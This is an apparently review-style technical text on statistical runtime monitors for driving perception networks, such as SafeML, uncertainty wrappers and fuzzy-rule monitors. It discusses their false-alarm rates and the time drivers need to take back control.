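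Aslansefat and colleagues tested SafeML II on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a public collection of photographs of 43 kinds of sign. They trained a small neural network, which classified 97.97% of the test images correctly. They had no live data, so they treated the test images as if they came from a moving car.

The researchers looked most closely at the 60 km/h sign, which has 1,410 training images and 450 test images. The network classified 435 of the test images correctly and 15 incorrectly. Each image was 30 by 30 pixels, with separate red, green and blue values. They compared the empirical cumulative distribution functions at each position and used 1,000 bootstrap rounds to calculate the p-values.

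The researchers displayed the Wasserstein distances as a map of the sign. The largest differences were in the middle, where the digits are, and differences were smaller in blue than in red and green. The map also highlighted parts of the background, but most of these disappeared after they discarded the distances with high p-values. They also show one misread sign that they think a person could identify "with careful observation", though a driver may have only a couple of seconds to do so.

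The researchers then used the distances to estimate the network's accuracy on five kinds of sign they considered important for safety. They compared their estimates with the lower Wilson bound, which Kläs and Sembach had used in a 2019 method called an uncertainty wrapper. This bound is a cautious estimate of accuracy based on the number of correct and incorrect answers in a test. For 435 correct answers out of 450, it is about 92.6% when z = 3.29053, the value the researchers chose. That value corresponds to 99.9% confidence, although they describe it as 99.99%.

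The Wasserstein estimate did best for three of the five signs. Anderson-Darling did better than Wasserstein for "crossroads ahead", and the Wilson bound did better for "yield". The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Wilson bound, which is deliberately lower than the most likely accuracy. An error of a few points on the low side is therefore expected, whereas an estimate that is too high could lead the car to rely on a wrong answer.

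The Wilson bound is calculated once from test results, so it stays the same when the car enters fog, which is a serious limitation. A full uncertainty wrapper is meant to address this. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) explains that the wrapper also takes into account the quality of the current input and whether the car is within its intended area, which it can check by GPS. The 2021 experiment compared SafeML II only with the bound and did not test whether either method would detect fog.

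### Sorting the images requires the right answers

*Keep your Distance* (Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, 2022), a later paper by the same research group, describes the traffic-sign experiment as comparing the set of misclassified images with randomly selected training images. The researchers could put the misread signs into one set because the test images have labels. The larger problem is that a moving car has no such labels, and it needs the monitor because it doesn't know which signs it has misread.

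A real buffer would contain mostly correctly read signs. The researchers used a buffer size of 15, which happens to be the number of misread 60 km/h signs. At the network's error rate of 1 in 30, an ordinary batch of 15 such signs would contain an average of 0.5 misread signs. If one sign were misread, the 14 correctly read signs would dominate the ECDFs and could easily hide it. The misread sign would also be in another class's buffer, because the car sorts images by the class the network assigns them.

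The experiment better represents a lasting problem that affects every image in the buffer, such as a dirty lens or an hour of fog. A monitor could plausibly detect such a problem even if it missed a single misread sign. Aslansefat and colleagues acknowledge that buffering may make SafeML II too slow to handle a sudden change.

On the road, a camera that takes 30 pictures per second could fill the buffer with 15 pictures of one sign in half a second, but they would be nearly identical. Their brightness values would vary much less than those of 1,410 training photographs, so even a clear sign might seem unusual. Waiting for 15 different signs would avoid this, but the car would have passed most of them before the monitor could give a result.

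### Chance differences among 2,700 pixel values

A colour image of 30 by 30 pixels contains 2,700 values. If the software tests each value at the 0.05 level, about 135 will appear to differ by chance, even if the live images come from the same source as the training images. Neighbouring pixels tend to change together, so these false positives can form patches that look meaningful on a map.

A common remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes a method that applies it to Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on a network's outputs. For 2,700 tests, the level would fall from 0.05 to about 0.0000185. The 1,000 bootstrap rounds in the traffic-sign experiment can't measure a p-value that small, because the smallest nonzero value they can give is 0.001. Measuring it would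 take at least 54,000 rounds. The correction is also conservative, as *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) points out, so it can miss real changes.

Aslansefat and colleagues don't describe a correction of this kind. Their filter still removes about 95% of the differences that arise by chance, which may be why the maps looked cleaner with it. But an engineer shouldn't treat each remaining pixel as evidence that the live images have changed.

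Testing pixels separately also ignores how they combine to form an image. Suppose someone takes a batch of 15 clear signs and, at each pixel position, shuffles the values among the 15 images. The signs would become meaningless patchworks, but each position would still have the same 15 values. Every ECDF would be unchanged, so SafeML II would produce the same result for the shuffled batch as for the original. A smaller version of this problem can occur on the road, because a sign that is slightly off-centre puts familiar values in unfamiliar positions. The researchers acknowledge that their method needs images that line up pixel by pixel.

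### A reversed rule and an unanswered question

One passage of the SafeML II paper mistakenly has the car accept the classifier's answer if the *distance* is higher than the threshold. A car that followed this rule would trust the images least like its training data and ask the driver about the most similar ones. An earlier passage correctly requires high *confidence*, and Farhad and colleagues (2022) also state the rule correctly, accepting an answer when the distance is small.

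Aslansefat and colleagues accept that SafeML II can't be used where the driver has too little time to decide, but they don't determine how much time is enough. Their experiment involved no drivers, so it provides no evidence that the final step, asking a human, leads to better decisions.

### Does a larger distance mean more mistakes?

SafeML is useful for safety only if larger distances go with more mistakes by the classifier. The 2020 argument for this starts with a classifier that separates two classes by whether a measurement is above or below a threshold T. If class 2 has the lower values, the classifier's error rates for the two classes add up to:

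1 − [F₂(T) − F₁(T)]

F₁ and F₂ are the two classes' cumulative distribution functions. A wide gap between them means the classes are easy to tell apart, so the classifier makes few mistakes.

Aslansefat and colleagues then replace the two classes with training data and live data. A wide gap now means that the live data are easy to distinguish from the training data. They use the largest gap as an approximate error rate, sometimes after adjusting its scale. The gap seems sensible as a warning sign, but it doesn't follow from the formula that it approximates the error rate. A classifier might read slightly dark signs correctly, and the researchers note that some classifiers can tolerate such changes. A classifier can also misread a sign whose pixel values are all ordinary.

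The first results show that the estimate can be much too high for a classifier that performs poorly. In an artificial dataset called XOR, no straight line can separate the two classes. A classifier limited to straight lines had a lowest accuracy of 51% across ten rounds of testing, but the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance gave an estimate of 77%, and a combination of the Wasserstein and Anderson-Darling distances gave 99%. For four more flexible classifiers, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov estimate was about 93%, reasonably close to their lowest accuracies of 97% to nearly 100%.

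In *Case study on the use of the SafeML approach*, Bergler, Tavakoli Kolagari and Lundqvist looked for the same relationship in more realistic data. They cut out individual objects from the street scenes in nuImages, a collection of 93,000 annotated images. The objects belonged to 23 classes, such as pedestrians, vehicles and roadblocks. They trained a network to classify these objects and calculated all five distances between the training and test images of each class.

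The network's average accuracy was 91%. It was least accurate on barriers, at 76%, and barriers also had unusually large distances. The researchers explain that this class contains several types of barrier that look quite different. They conclude that distance and accuracy are related in complex driving data too, and that a car could use SafeML to check when the driver needs to take over.

The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. The training and test images came from the same collection, so the researchers did not test a change of weather, city or camera. They may only have found that a class with very varied images is harder to recognize. They also present the relationship in graphs without saying how strong it is, and the barriers may account for much of it. Their software was too slow to run in a moving car, and they had not yet set a threshold for the alarm.

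### Replacing pixels with network features

Later versions of SafeML mostly stopped comparing individual pixels. In *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate* (2023), Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues argue that a single pixel doesn't represent an image well. They passed each traffic sign image through the classifier and took the 100 values from its last layer. They then used principal component analysis, a standard technique, to combine these into 11 values that preserved at least 85% of the variation. Distances based on these 11 values separated familiar and unfamiliar images more clearly than pixel distances did, and the software had far fewer comparisons to make.

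In their master's thesis *Enhancing Safety in AI-Based Object Detection*, supervised at Volvo Cars, Chen and Wang (2025) also compared raw images with features, which are values from inside a network. They chose features for monitoring an object detector. In simulated streets, the detector generally performed worse as the features moved further from those of the training images. They did not test the monitor on real roads.

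Comparing features solves part of the patchwork problem because each feature depends on many pixels. But the monitor then relies on the network it is supposed to check. If the network turns a foggy 60 sign into almost the same features as a clear 80 sign in the training data, the distance between them will be small and the monitor won't raise an alert. Comparing pixel values might have revealed the fog, so it could make sense to monitor both.

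Fraunhofer IESE, a German research institute that helped develop SafeML, has published two demonstrations. In *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 1)*, adding effects such as fog, snow or blur to images of traffic signs and photographs of people increased their distance from the training data on every distance measure.

Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* replaces the choice between "trust" and "don't trust" with a score from 0 to 1. Engineers give the software batches of images on which the classifier makes more and more mistakes, then fit a curve that converts distance from the training data into expected inaccuracy. The score ranged from 0 to 0.11 in ten batches of traffic signs and from 0.88 to 1 in ten batches of photographed house numbers. This is an easy test because a traffic-sign classifier isn't meant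 to read house numbers.

In a second comparison, closer to driving, the institute gave street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset to a person detector trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The score was at most 0.15 for COCO and between 0.43 and 0.47 for Cityscapes. But the institute does not report how many people the detector missed in the street scenes. The detector may have worked well despite the different style of photograph, in which case a score of 0.45 would be a false alarm.

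### SMILE, an explanation method based on the same distances

SafeML can detect that an image is unusual, but it can't explain why the classifier read it as an 80. *Explaining black boxes with a SMILE* (Aslansefat, Hashemian and colleagues, 2023) uses the same distances to explain such classifications. SMILE is a variation of LIME, and both methods fit a simple linear model to the network's outputs for partly hidden images. They differ in how they measure the closeness of an altered image to the original.

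For images, LIME compares lists of which patches are visible. SMILE compares the original and altered images themselves, usually with the Wasserstein distance W, and gives each altered image the weight

w = exp(−W² / σ²)

where σ controls how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows. Suppose the software hides patches by painting them grey. Painting over a patch of grey sky barely changes the image, so SMILE still treats the result as very close to the original. LIME counts it as a hidden patch like any other.

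For the misread sign, an engineer would see the patches with the largest positive weights in the linear model. If they covered the first digit, the network was at least using a relevant part of the sign. If they covered a tree behind it, the engineer could look for similar trees in the training images of signs marked 80. SMILE measures the distance between an image and its altered copies, so it doesn't compare the sign with those training images.

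The evidence that SMILE improves on LIME is mixed. In one test, the researchers used a model designed to deceive explanation methods and measured how much of each explanation pointed to an unrelated feature. The share was 0.996 for LIME, 0.321 for SMILE and 0.249 for SHAP, where 0 is best. SMILE was much harder to deceive than LIME but did slightly worse than SHAP, although the researchers state in their summary that SMILE did better than both.

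The researchers also compared the methods on a photograph of a dog by measuring how well the highlighted area matched the animal. SMILE scored 0.583 and LIME scored 0.508. When the measure included the strength of the highlighting, LIME scored slightly higher, at 0.0289 against 0.0282. One photograph isn't enough to show which method is better, and they describe SMILE's advantages as modest.

SMILE took four to five minutes to analyse the photograph, compared with about one minute for LIME. That is fast enough for an engineer or investigator but too slow for a driver. Later work has extended SMILE to other kinds of model and data, including generative AI in *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) and geographical data in *Geo-SMILE* (2026).

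### Using the alarm in a platoon

A car could also respond to the alarm on its own. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) simulates a platoon, in which automated vehicles closely follow a human-driven one. Each following vehicle reads speed-limit signs with a neural network, and SafeML checks whether the reading is trustworthy.

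The result goes into a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables with a table of probabilities for each. The other variables include the vehicle's speed, its distance from the vehicle ahead and the accuracy of its sensors. The network calculates the probability of each of six states, from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure". In a critical failure, the vehicle should switch to a fallback mode, such as a limited form of adaptive cruise control.

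This version of SafeML avoids one of the problems with the 2021 experiment by comparing each image with the training images of the class that the classifier *predicted*, since that prediction would be available in a moving vehicle. It also checks single images, so it doesn't have to wait for a buffer to fill. The software calculates separate p-values for red, green and blue, and flags the image as unreliable if the lowest is 0.01 or less. Once again, a sentence in the explanation reverses the rule, saying that the software flags an image only when all three p-values are above 0.01.

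The researchers report detailed results for two misread signs, a 70 that the classifier read as 60 and an 80 that it read as 120. SafeML flagged both. The second mistake is more dangerous because a vehicle that acted on it could drive 40 km/h too fast.

SafeML's alarm has a large effect on the Bayesian network's output. When a vehicle was driving below the speed limit it had read and SafeML raised no alarm, the probability of "fully safe" was 42.5% and that of "critical ML failure" was 4.1%. With the alarm, these changed to 2.4% and 54.1%, even though the speed, distance and sensor readings were all acceptable. The alarm alone would therefore make the vehicle switch to the fallback mode.

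In the researchers' table of ten cases with SafeML in use, the classifier misread the sign in six. SafeML flagged all six, but it also flagged two of the four signs the classifier had read correctly. The researchers consider such false alarms acceptable because the fallback is safe and "non-disruptive". They tested this only in simulation, and a real vehicle that repeatedly changed mode could disturb the traffic behind it.

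Two false alarms in four cases are weak evidence of the true rate, because the researchers mainly selected misread signs. False alarms may also be much more common than this, because one photograph usually contains a much narrower range of brightness than hundreds of photographs together, so even a clear sign may differ significantly from the combined training images of its class. The researchers show that the brightness values of a misread sign formed a narrow peak compared with the training images, and take this as evidence that the sign was unusual. They would need to make the same comparison for many correctly read signs to find out whether those look any different.

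## How reliable a statistical alarm is

An alarm helps a person only if it is usually right and comes early enough to act on. For SafeML, both depend on how many images the monitor collects and how large a distance triggers the alarm. The original work left these choices to experts. *Keep your Distance*, the 2022 paper by Farhad and colleagues, proposes a method for making them.

### Sample size and delay

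The method starts with power analysis. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a difference that really exists. Engineers choose the power they want, estimate the size of the difference and calculate how many samples they need. Farhad and colleagues measured the size of the difference with Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two averages by the standard deviation s:

d = (mean₁ − mean₂) / s

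A standard comparison of two averages, with 80% power and a 5% chance of a false positive, needs roughly 15.7 / d² samples in each group, where d is the difference between the averages in standard deviations. Each group needs about 63 samples to detect a difference of half a standard deviation and about 250 to detect a quarter of one, so halving the difference makes the wait for enough samples four times as long.

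The researchers applied the method in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, where they gave a car three driving styles. The "safe" style stayed 30% below the speed limit and obeyed every sign, the "moderate" one drove at the limit and ignored half the signs, and the "dangerous" one drove 30% above the limit and ignored all the signs. They trained classifiers on the recorded data, apparently to recognize the driving style. The largest sample size the power analysis gave for any style was 91. They multiplied this by 1.3 as a margin and settled on 120, which is four seconds of driving at 30 frames per second.

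A car at 50 km/h covers about 56 metres in the four seconds that buffer takes to fill. The delay can be longer. If fog begins halfway through a batch, the first batch recorded entirely in fog ends six seconds after the fog began, when the car has travelled 83 metres. A smaller batch fills faster but is more likely to miss a small change. Fraunhofer IESE used 50 images per batch in its demonstration, which would take 1.7 seconds and 23 metres at the same frame rate.

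Standard power analysis assumes that the samples are independent, but consecutive frames from one car are nearly identical. A camera with twice the frame rate would fill the buffer in two seconds, but the extra frames would add hardly any information about the road. The four seconds may therefore be too short to give the test the power the researchers wanted.

### Thresholds and the CARLA results

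To set the threshold, Farhad and colleagues measured the distance between the training data and the samples that the classifier got wrong during development. For one classifier, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance averaged 0.083 for misclassified samples and 0.019 for correctly classified ones. They started with the threshold at the distance of the misclassified samples, then raised it in steps of a tenth of a standard deviation and recorded how the alarms changed.

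They counted a batch as right if the classifier got 80% of it right, or 96 of the 120 samples, and as wrong only if every sample was wrong. They chose this extreme definition of a wrong batch to keep false alarms low, but it makes the monitor's task much easier. A batch with 60 mistakes counts as neither right nor wrong, so the results don't show whether the monitor would detect a classifier that had started to fail half the time.

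For the moderate driving style, the researchers found a usable threshold for every distance except Kolmogorov-Smirnov. For the dangerous style, they describe the ratio of true to false alarms as "exceptionally worse". Results were similar in two other simulated towns. The driving styles are crude, and the researchers did not intend them as realistic models of risk. Still, a threshold that works for one way of driving may work badly for another, and a car can't predict which conditions it will meet.

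The same paper reports a much better result for traffic signs, where a suitable threshold completely separated right from wrong classifications. The original classifier was 99.73% accurate and made few mistakes to study, so the researchers removed one kind of sign from its training data, which lowered the accuracy to 97.5%. Most of the mistakes then involved the removed sign. The experiment shows that the monitor can detect an unknown kind of sign, which is easier than detecting that the classifier has misread a known one.

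### Base rates and false alarms

Even a monitor with good test results can produce mostly false alarms if mistakes are rare. Take an invented example in which 1 batch in 1,000 is wrong. The monitor catches 95% of the wrong batches and also flags 5% of the right ones. The share of alarms that are true is:

(0.001 × 0.95) / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.019

Under 2% of the alarms are true. Four-second batches come to 900 an hour, so the driver hears about 45 false alarms an hour, or one every 80 seconds, and less than one true alarm. Most drivers would soon ignore the alarm or switch it off. For half of the alarms to be true, the monitor would have to flag only about 1 in 1,000 of the right batches while still catching as many of the wrong ones.

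The car could wait for two alarms in a row before responding, which would double the wait to eight seconds. If batches were independent, this would reduce the false alarms to about two per hour. But successive batches show much the same road, so whatever caused the first false alarm will often cause the second.

The same monitor could be quite useful to an engineer. The 46 or so batches it flags add up to about three minutes of video per hour of driving, and an engineer who watched that video would find 95% of the wrong batches.

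Results from real driving data are less favourable than those for the invented monitor. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tested a monitor for a network that detects objects in laser scans. The monitor summarizes values from inside the network over four frames (1.5 seconds) and estimates whether the network has missed an object. A frame counted as an error if the network missed any road user up to 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side, which happened in 918 of 6,019 test frames, or about 15%.

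The last column of the table follows from the other two and this 15% error rate.

| Share of errors the monitor catches | Share of error-free frames it flags | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 27% |
| 80% | 50% | 22% |
| 90% | 64% | 20% |
| 95% | 76% | 18% |

A random alarm would be correct 15% of the time, so the strictest setting is barely better than chance. If the network missed an object in only 1% of frames, about 1.4% of alarms would be correct at the 90% setting. A version of the monitor that also used a later layer of the network ranked frames about equally well with windows from half a second to 3.5 seconds, although the longest window somewhat reduced false alarms at the strictest setting. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore present the monitor as an extra signal, requiring little computation, to combine with other evidence.

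Another alarm, based on the detector's own confidence, did worse than guessing. Frames with a missed object tend to contain many objects, and the detector is usually very confident about at least one of them.

### Unfamiliar input and wrong output

SafeML tests whether the input is unfamiliar, but a driver needs to know whether the output is wrong. The monitor may raise a false alarm when the network correctly classifies a sign with a little snow on it, and may miss the error when the network misclassifies an ordinary-looking sign.

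*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) makes precise the difference between out-of-distribution detection and what it calls out-of-model-scope detection. Out-of-distribution detection looks for inputs that do not come from the same source as the training data, while out-of-model-scope detection looks for inputs on which a particular network is wrong. Which inputs are out of distribution therefore depends only on the data, but which are out of model scope changes whenever somebody retrains the network.

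Unfamiliarity also has no clear boundary, because nothing in an image determines how much change makes it unfamiliar. In one example, the researchers tested a network that classified 93.7% of ordinary test photographs correctly. As they brightened the photographs in steps, its accuracy fell to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%.

A perfect detector would accept every ordinary photograph and reject every photograph brightened to the level where the network's accuracy is 55.2%. Given 100 of each, it would on average accept 6.3 misclassified photographs and reject 44.8 misclassified ones. It would therefore catch 88% of the mistakes, but 55% of its alarms would be for photographs that the network classified correctly.

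Guérin and colleagues simulated such perfect detectors for two networks and 27 sets of unfamiliar images. Each set contained either new kinds of object, photographs that had been blurred, brightened or coarsened, or images altered to deceive the network. Even with new kinds of object, where every answer has to be wrong, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of all the network's mistakes in the median case, and it missed more with the other sets. The ranking of six real monitors also depended on whether the researchers scored them on unfamiliar images or on mistakes. The experiments used small photographs from standard collections rather than driving scenes, but the logic doesn't depend on what the photographs show.

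Later work has mostly strengthened the criticism. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that many detectors can't reliably recognize unfamiliar input either. A detector that uses a network's features tests whether those features are unusual, and they may not be even when the input is unfamiliar. The researchers trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network had never needed to learn to tell dogs from cats, so its features for the two largely overlapped. A common distance measure scored 0.537 at telling the dogs from the familiar images, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

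The later versions of SafeML, which compare features instead of pixels, share this weakness. Li and colleagues could improve detection by choosing the most useful features, but the features that worked best for one kind of unfamiliar image worsened detection of others.

The alternative is to train a monitor on the network's mistakes. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, did this for a network that finds people in photographs. Their monitor compares the network's internal values with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision model, and rejects a photograph if the two don't match. They set the monitor to reject about 5% of the photographs in which the network had found everyone.

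Without a monitor, the network found 64.3% of the people. Three detectors of unfamiliar images barely helped, raising this to between 65.1% and 65.5% in the photographs they accepted. The monitor trained on mistakes raised it to 84.5%. It doesn't find the people the network missed in the photographs it rejects, so a car would still have to decide what to do about those photographs.

Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that part of the monitor's advantage comes from learning from examples of mistakes. A simpler monitor with the same examples reached 69.1%. The advantage shrank in unfamiliar conditions. In photographs of rain, snow and fog, the share of people found rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. Averaged over that set and five others, such as cartoons and sketches, the share was only 34.2% with the monitor, compared with 32.8% for the best detector of unfamiliar images. The paper's conclusion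 nevertheless gives 85% for both familiar and new kinds of image. The researchers haven't measured how long the monitor takes, and it has to run a second large network.

Training a monitor on mistakes doesn't guarantee a good alarm. The monitor that Yatbaz and colleagues tested on laser scans was also trained this way, and it wasn't a good alarm. Its result isn't directly comparable with the one from crowded photographs. People in crowds are easy to miss, so a monitor could do fairly well on those photographs just by rejecting crowds, which would help less on a road with one pedestrian.

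Monitors for unfamiliar input are still useful. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) reviewed the field in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* and concluded that methods that examine the raw image are good at detecting defective sensors and changes in light or weather, but poor at detecting subtle changes in what the image shows. They also warned that published evaluations conflict. In an earlier study, some of the same researchers retested several methods that had performed well in the original papers and got unsatisfactory results.

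Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, propose combining monitors for operating conditions, unfamiliar data and model mistakes. An example from Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, shows why one kind isn't enough. A Chinese road sign is outside the operating limits of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is within those limits, but the training data may contain too few examples of it. The network may still have failed to learn a third sign that appears often in the data, and only a monitor for model mistakes is designed to catch that failure.

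### Uncertainty wrappers

An uncertainty wrapper estimates how often a network is wrong in conditions like the current ones. It checks whether the car is within its intended area and measures the quality of the input. A decision tree, which is a series of questions, then uses those measurements to sort the images into groups.

For the foggy sign, the tree might sort images first by how far the camera can see and then by how large the sign is in the image. Suppose 1,000 labelled images fall into the group "poor visibility, small sign" and the network misread 80 of them. The wrapper would report an uncertainty slightly above 8% for the next such image, because it adds a margin for having only 1,000 examples. Engineers must calculate these rates from images they did not use to build the tree, and *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* adds that the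 images must be representative of the intended conditions.

Because this estimate comes from counted mistakes, it corrects one weakness of statistical distance. Fog that doesn't harm the network produces a low uncertainty, however strange the images look. But the estimate still applies to the whole group. If one foggy sign is legible and the next is illegible, both get an uncertainty of about 8% unless the tree has a question that separates them. A tiny change in visibility can also move a sign into another group and change its estimate abruptly.

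Experts can read the tree and check whether its questions make sense. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) gives this as a reason for using a tree. The car could also display the answers that led to a high uncertainty, such as "poor visibility, small sign", which would tell someone much more than "8%" alone.

### A monitor that gives its reasons

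Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, built a monitor whose rules refer to conditions a person can recognize. It describes each camera image by the weather, scene and time of day, together with its brightness, contrast and clearness. The software sorts images into groups, each with a typical example p, and calculates how strongly a new set of conditions o belongs to a group:

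μ = 1 / (1 + ‖o − p‖² / σ²)

Here σ² reflects how spread out the group is. The membership value is 1 for conditions identical to the typical example and 0.5 for conditions at a distance of σ from it. Membership is "fuzzy" because it can be partial. Each group has a rule that predicts whether the object detector will miss something.

After training on 6,127 images, the monitor had ten groups of images, and its rules predicted missed objects for two of them. One group consisted of very dark images of city streets on clear nights, where missed objects are unsurprising. The other consisted of certain images of city streets on overcast days, which differed from other such images in their brightness, contrast and clearness values. The description "overcast, city street, daytime" is easy to read but would puzzle a driver, because most drives in those conditions are uneventful.

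The researchers then tested it as a live alarm, alongside other monitors that they trained on the same data. The table shows the results for the most dangerous misses, those that could lead to a collision with a stopped car ahead. All figures are percentages of the test images.

| Monitor | Dangerous misses caught | Dangerous misses not caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 43.1 |
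| Gaussian naive Bayes | 0.22 | 0.35 | 39.1 |
| Decision tree | 0.11 | 0.38 | 39.6 |
| Neural network | 0.48 | 0.09 | 76.9 |
| Fuzzy rules | 0 | 0.50 | 3.2 |

The fuzzy monitor had by far the fewest false alarms, but it caught none of the dangerous misses. It caught about 4% of the errors when missed objects of every kind were counted. Salvi and colleagues attribute the small benefit to having already excluded the worst conditions, which left the monitor little to improve. That explanation is plausible for the dangerous misses, which were rare, but less so for misses overall, because the detector still missed something in roughly 40% of the remaining images.

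The figures are also inconsistent. Every monitor watched the same detector, so the caught and uncaught misses should add up to the same total in each row, but the totals range from 0.38% to 0.57%. In any case, the dangerous misses come to only about a dozen images, which is too few to rank the monitors with confidence.

The rules seem more useful before the drive than during it. Engineers can read them, look at the typical images and decide that the system should not operate on dark city streets. A moving car would need another component to recognize the weather and scene, which people had labelled in these images.

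### Risk monitoring with few labels

Engineers can also check the network's answers directly if somebody supplies the correct ones. Labelling everything would be too expensive, so Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few human labels with many labels from a second model. Their estimate of the error rate is:

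R = η·A + (B − η·C)

A is the second model's estimate of the error rate on the unlabelled images. B is the true error rate on the images that people labelled, and C is the second model's estimate for those same images. η sets how much weight the second model gets. Suppose η is 1, the second model's estimates are 4% for the unlabelled images and 5% for the labelled ones, and people find 6% errors on the labelled ones. The second model's estimate is one percentage point too low on the labelled images, so the final estimate is 4% + 1% = 5%.

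The software calculates a cautious lower limit for the average error rate since monitoring began. It raises an alarm when this limit exceeds a cautious upper limit for the original error rate by more than an agreed tolerance. The method caps the probability of *ever* raising a false alarm, however long it runs, even if the second model is poor. The researchers set this cap at a fairly generous 25% in most tests. By contrast, the 5% in the invented example with 900 batches per hour applied to each batch separately, so false alarms kept accumulating.

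The drawback is a long delay. In one test, researchers gradually added noise to photographs, with one human label and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The average error rate passed the tolerated level at step 600, and the alarm came at about step 760. With human labels alone, the alarm came at about step 800, and a method without any human labels raised no alarm during the test. If engineers labelled one image per hour, the 160-step delay would last almost a week. The monitor uses the average error rate since the start, so a long good record also hides a recent problem for a while.

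Zhang and colleagues tested the method on photographs, language models and telecommunications, but not on driving. The method suits an engineer who wants to know whether a network has become worse since its release, but it can't warn a driver about the next sign.

### What a person learns from the alarm

Another kind of monitor compares several perception systems. In *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), models that use different sensors each produce a list of objects, and a majority must confirm any object in the area that matters for safety. If the lists differ by more than a set tolerance, the monitor raises a flag and excludes the inconsistent results. A person could learn which object the models disagree about. But no flag appears if every model misses the same pedestrian, and the majority is wrong if only one of three models detects the pedestrian.

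The table shows what a person could learn from each monitor when the network reads a 60 km/h sign in fog as 80. It assumes that engineers have adapted each monitor to traffic signs and that each one raises an alarm.

| Monitor | Information for the person | Reason or only a score? |
|---|---|---|
| SafeML with image features | The recent images differ from the training images by a certain distance | Score |
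| Fraunhofer IESE's version | The expected share of mistakes in the batch | Score |
| Monitors trained on mistakes | The network has probably made a mistake in this image | Score |
| Uncertainty wrapper | How often the network is wrong in similar conditions, and which conditions these are | Both, if the car displays the conditions |
| Fuzzy rules | The weather, scene, time of day and image quality that make the network unreliable | Reason |
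| Risk monitoring | The network's average error rate has risen too far | Score, for engineers |
| Comparison of several systems | Which reading the systems disagree about | Reason |

Some reasons in the table are more helpful than others. Mistakes are common in poor visibility, but it may have nothing to do with this particular mistake. A driver given that reason can still slow down, but wouldn't know what to do with a score of 0.45.

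The most specific reason for an alarm is a disagreement between the stored map and the camera. If the map gives the limit as 60 and the camera reads 80, the dashboard could show both numbers, and the driver would only have to look at the sign to see which is right, provided it is still ahead of the car. This also works when the map is wrong, for example at new roadworks.

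## Handing control back to the driver

When a monitor raises an alarm, the driver has to notice it, work out what is wrong and respond, often within a few seconds. Engineers call this transfer of control from the software to the driver a takeover.

Suppose a Level 3 car is driving at 100 km/h on a motorway while the person in the driver's seat reads a message on a phone. A broken-down van blocks the lane ahead, and the car issues a takeover request. The time budget is the time between this request and the moment the software reaches its limit, which in this case is when the car reaches the van. At this speed, the car covers about 28 metres every second.

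### The stages of a takeover

1. **Alarm.** The car makes a sound, vibrates the seat or shows a message.
2. **Noticing.** The driver realizes that the signal is a request to take over.
3. **Looking.** The driver looks up from the phone at the road.
4. **Understanding.** The driver sees that the van isn't moving and checks whether the next lane is free.
5. **Deciding.** The driver chooses to brake or to change lanes.
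6. **Acting.** The driver puts down the phone, takes hold of the wheel, and brakes or steers.

These stages can overlap, since a driver may grab the wheel before understanding what is wrong. Researchers also disagree about when a takeover ends. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) explain in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* that some studies treat it as over when the driver touches the wheel or presses a button. Others wait for the first deliberate input, usually turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%. The time to touch the wheel varies little between situations, probably because it is partly a reflex, so it is a poor measure of how long the driver needs to understand the road.

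### Measured takeover times

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. Take-over time ran from the request, or from a visible hazard, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The 520 average times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. In 2.72 seconds, the car approaching the van would travel 76 metres.

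The table shows how the average changed when researchers altered one condition within the same study.

| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| The driver holds a device | 1.33 seconds longer |
| The driver's eyes are closed beforehand* | 1.19 seconds longer |
| The driver does a visual task with free hands | 0.29 seconds longer |
| The driver takes over for the second time | 1.00 second shorter |
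| The request uses sound instead of only a visual signal* | 1.41 seconds shorter |
| The car gives a longer time budget | 1.35 seconds longer |

*Based on five or fewer studies.

Holding a phone hinders a takeover more than reading does. Zhang and colleagues suggest mounting the screen and recommend against allowing handheld devices wherever takeovers can be urgent.

Drivers who have more time use some of it to check the mirrors or adjust their position. The average takeover time was 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations and 3.95 seconds when there was little urgency. A long takeover time may therefore reflect a careful driver, and the last row does not mean that a longer time budget is harmful.

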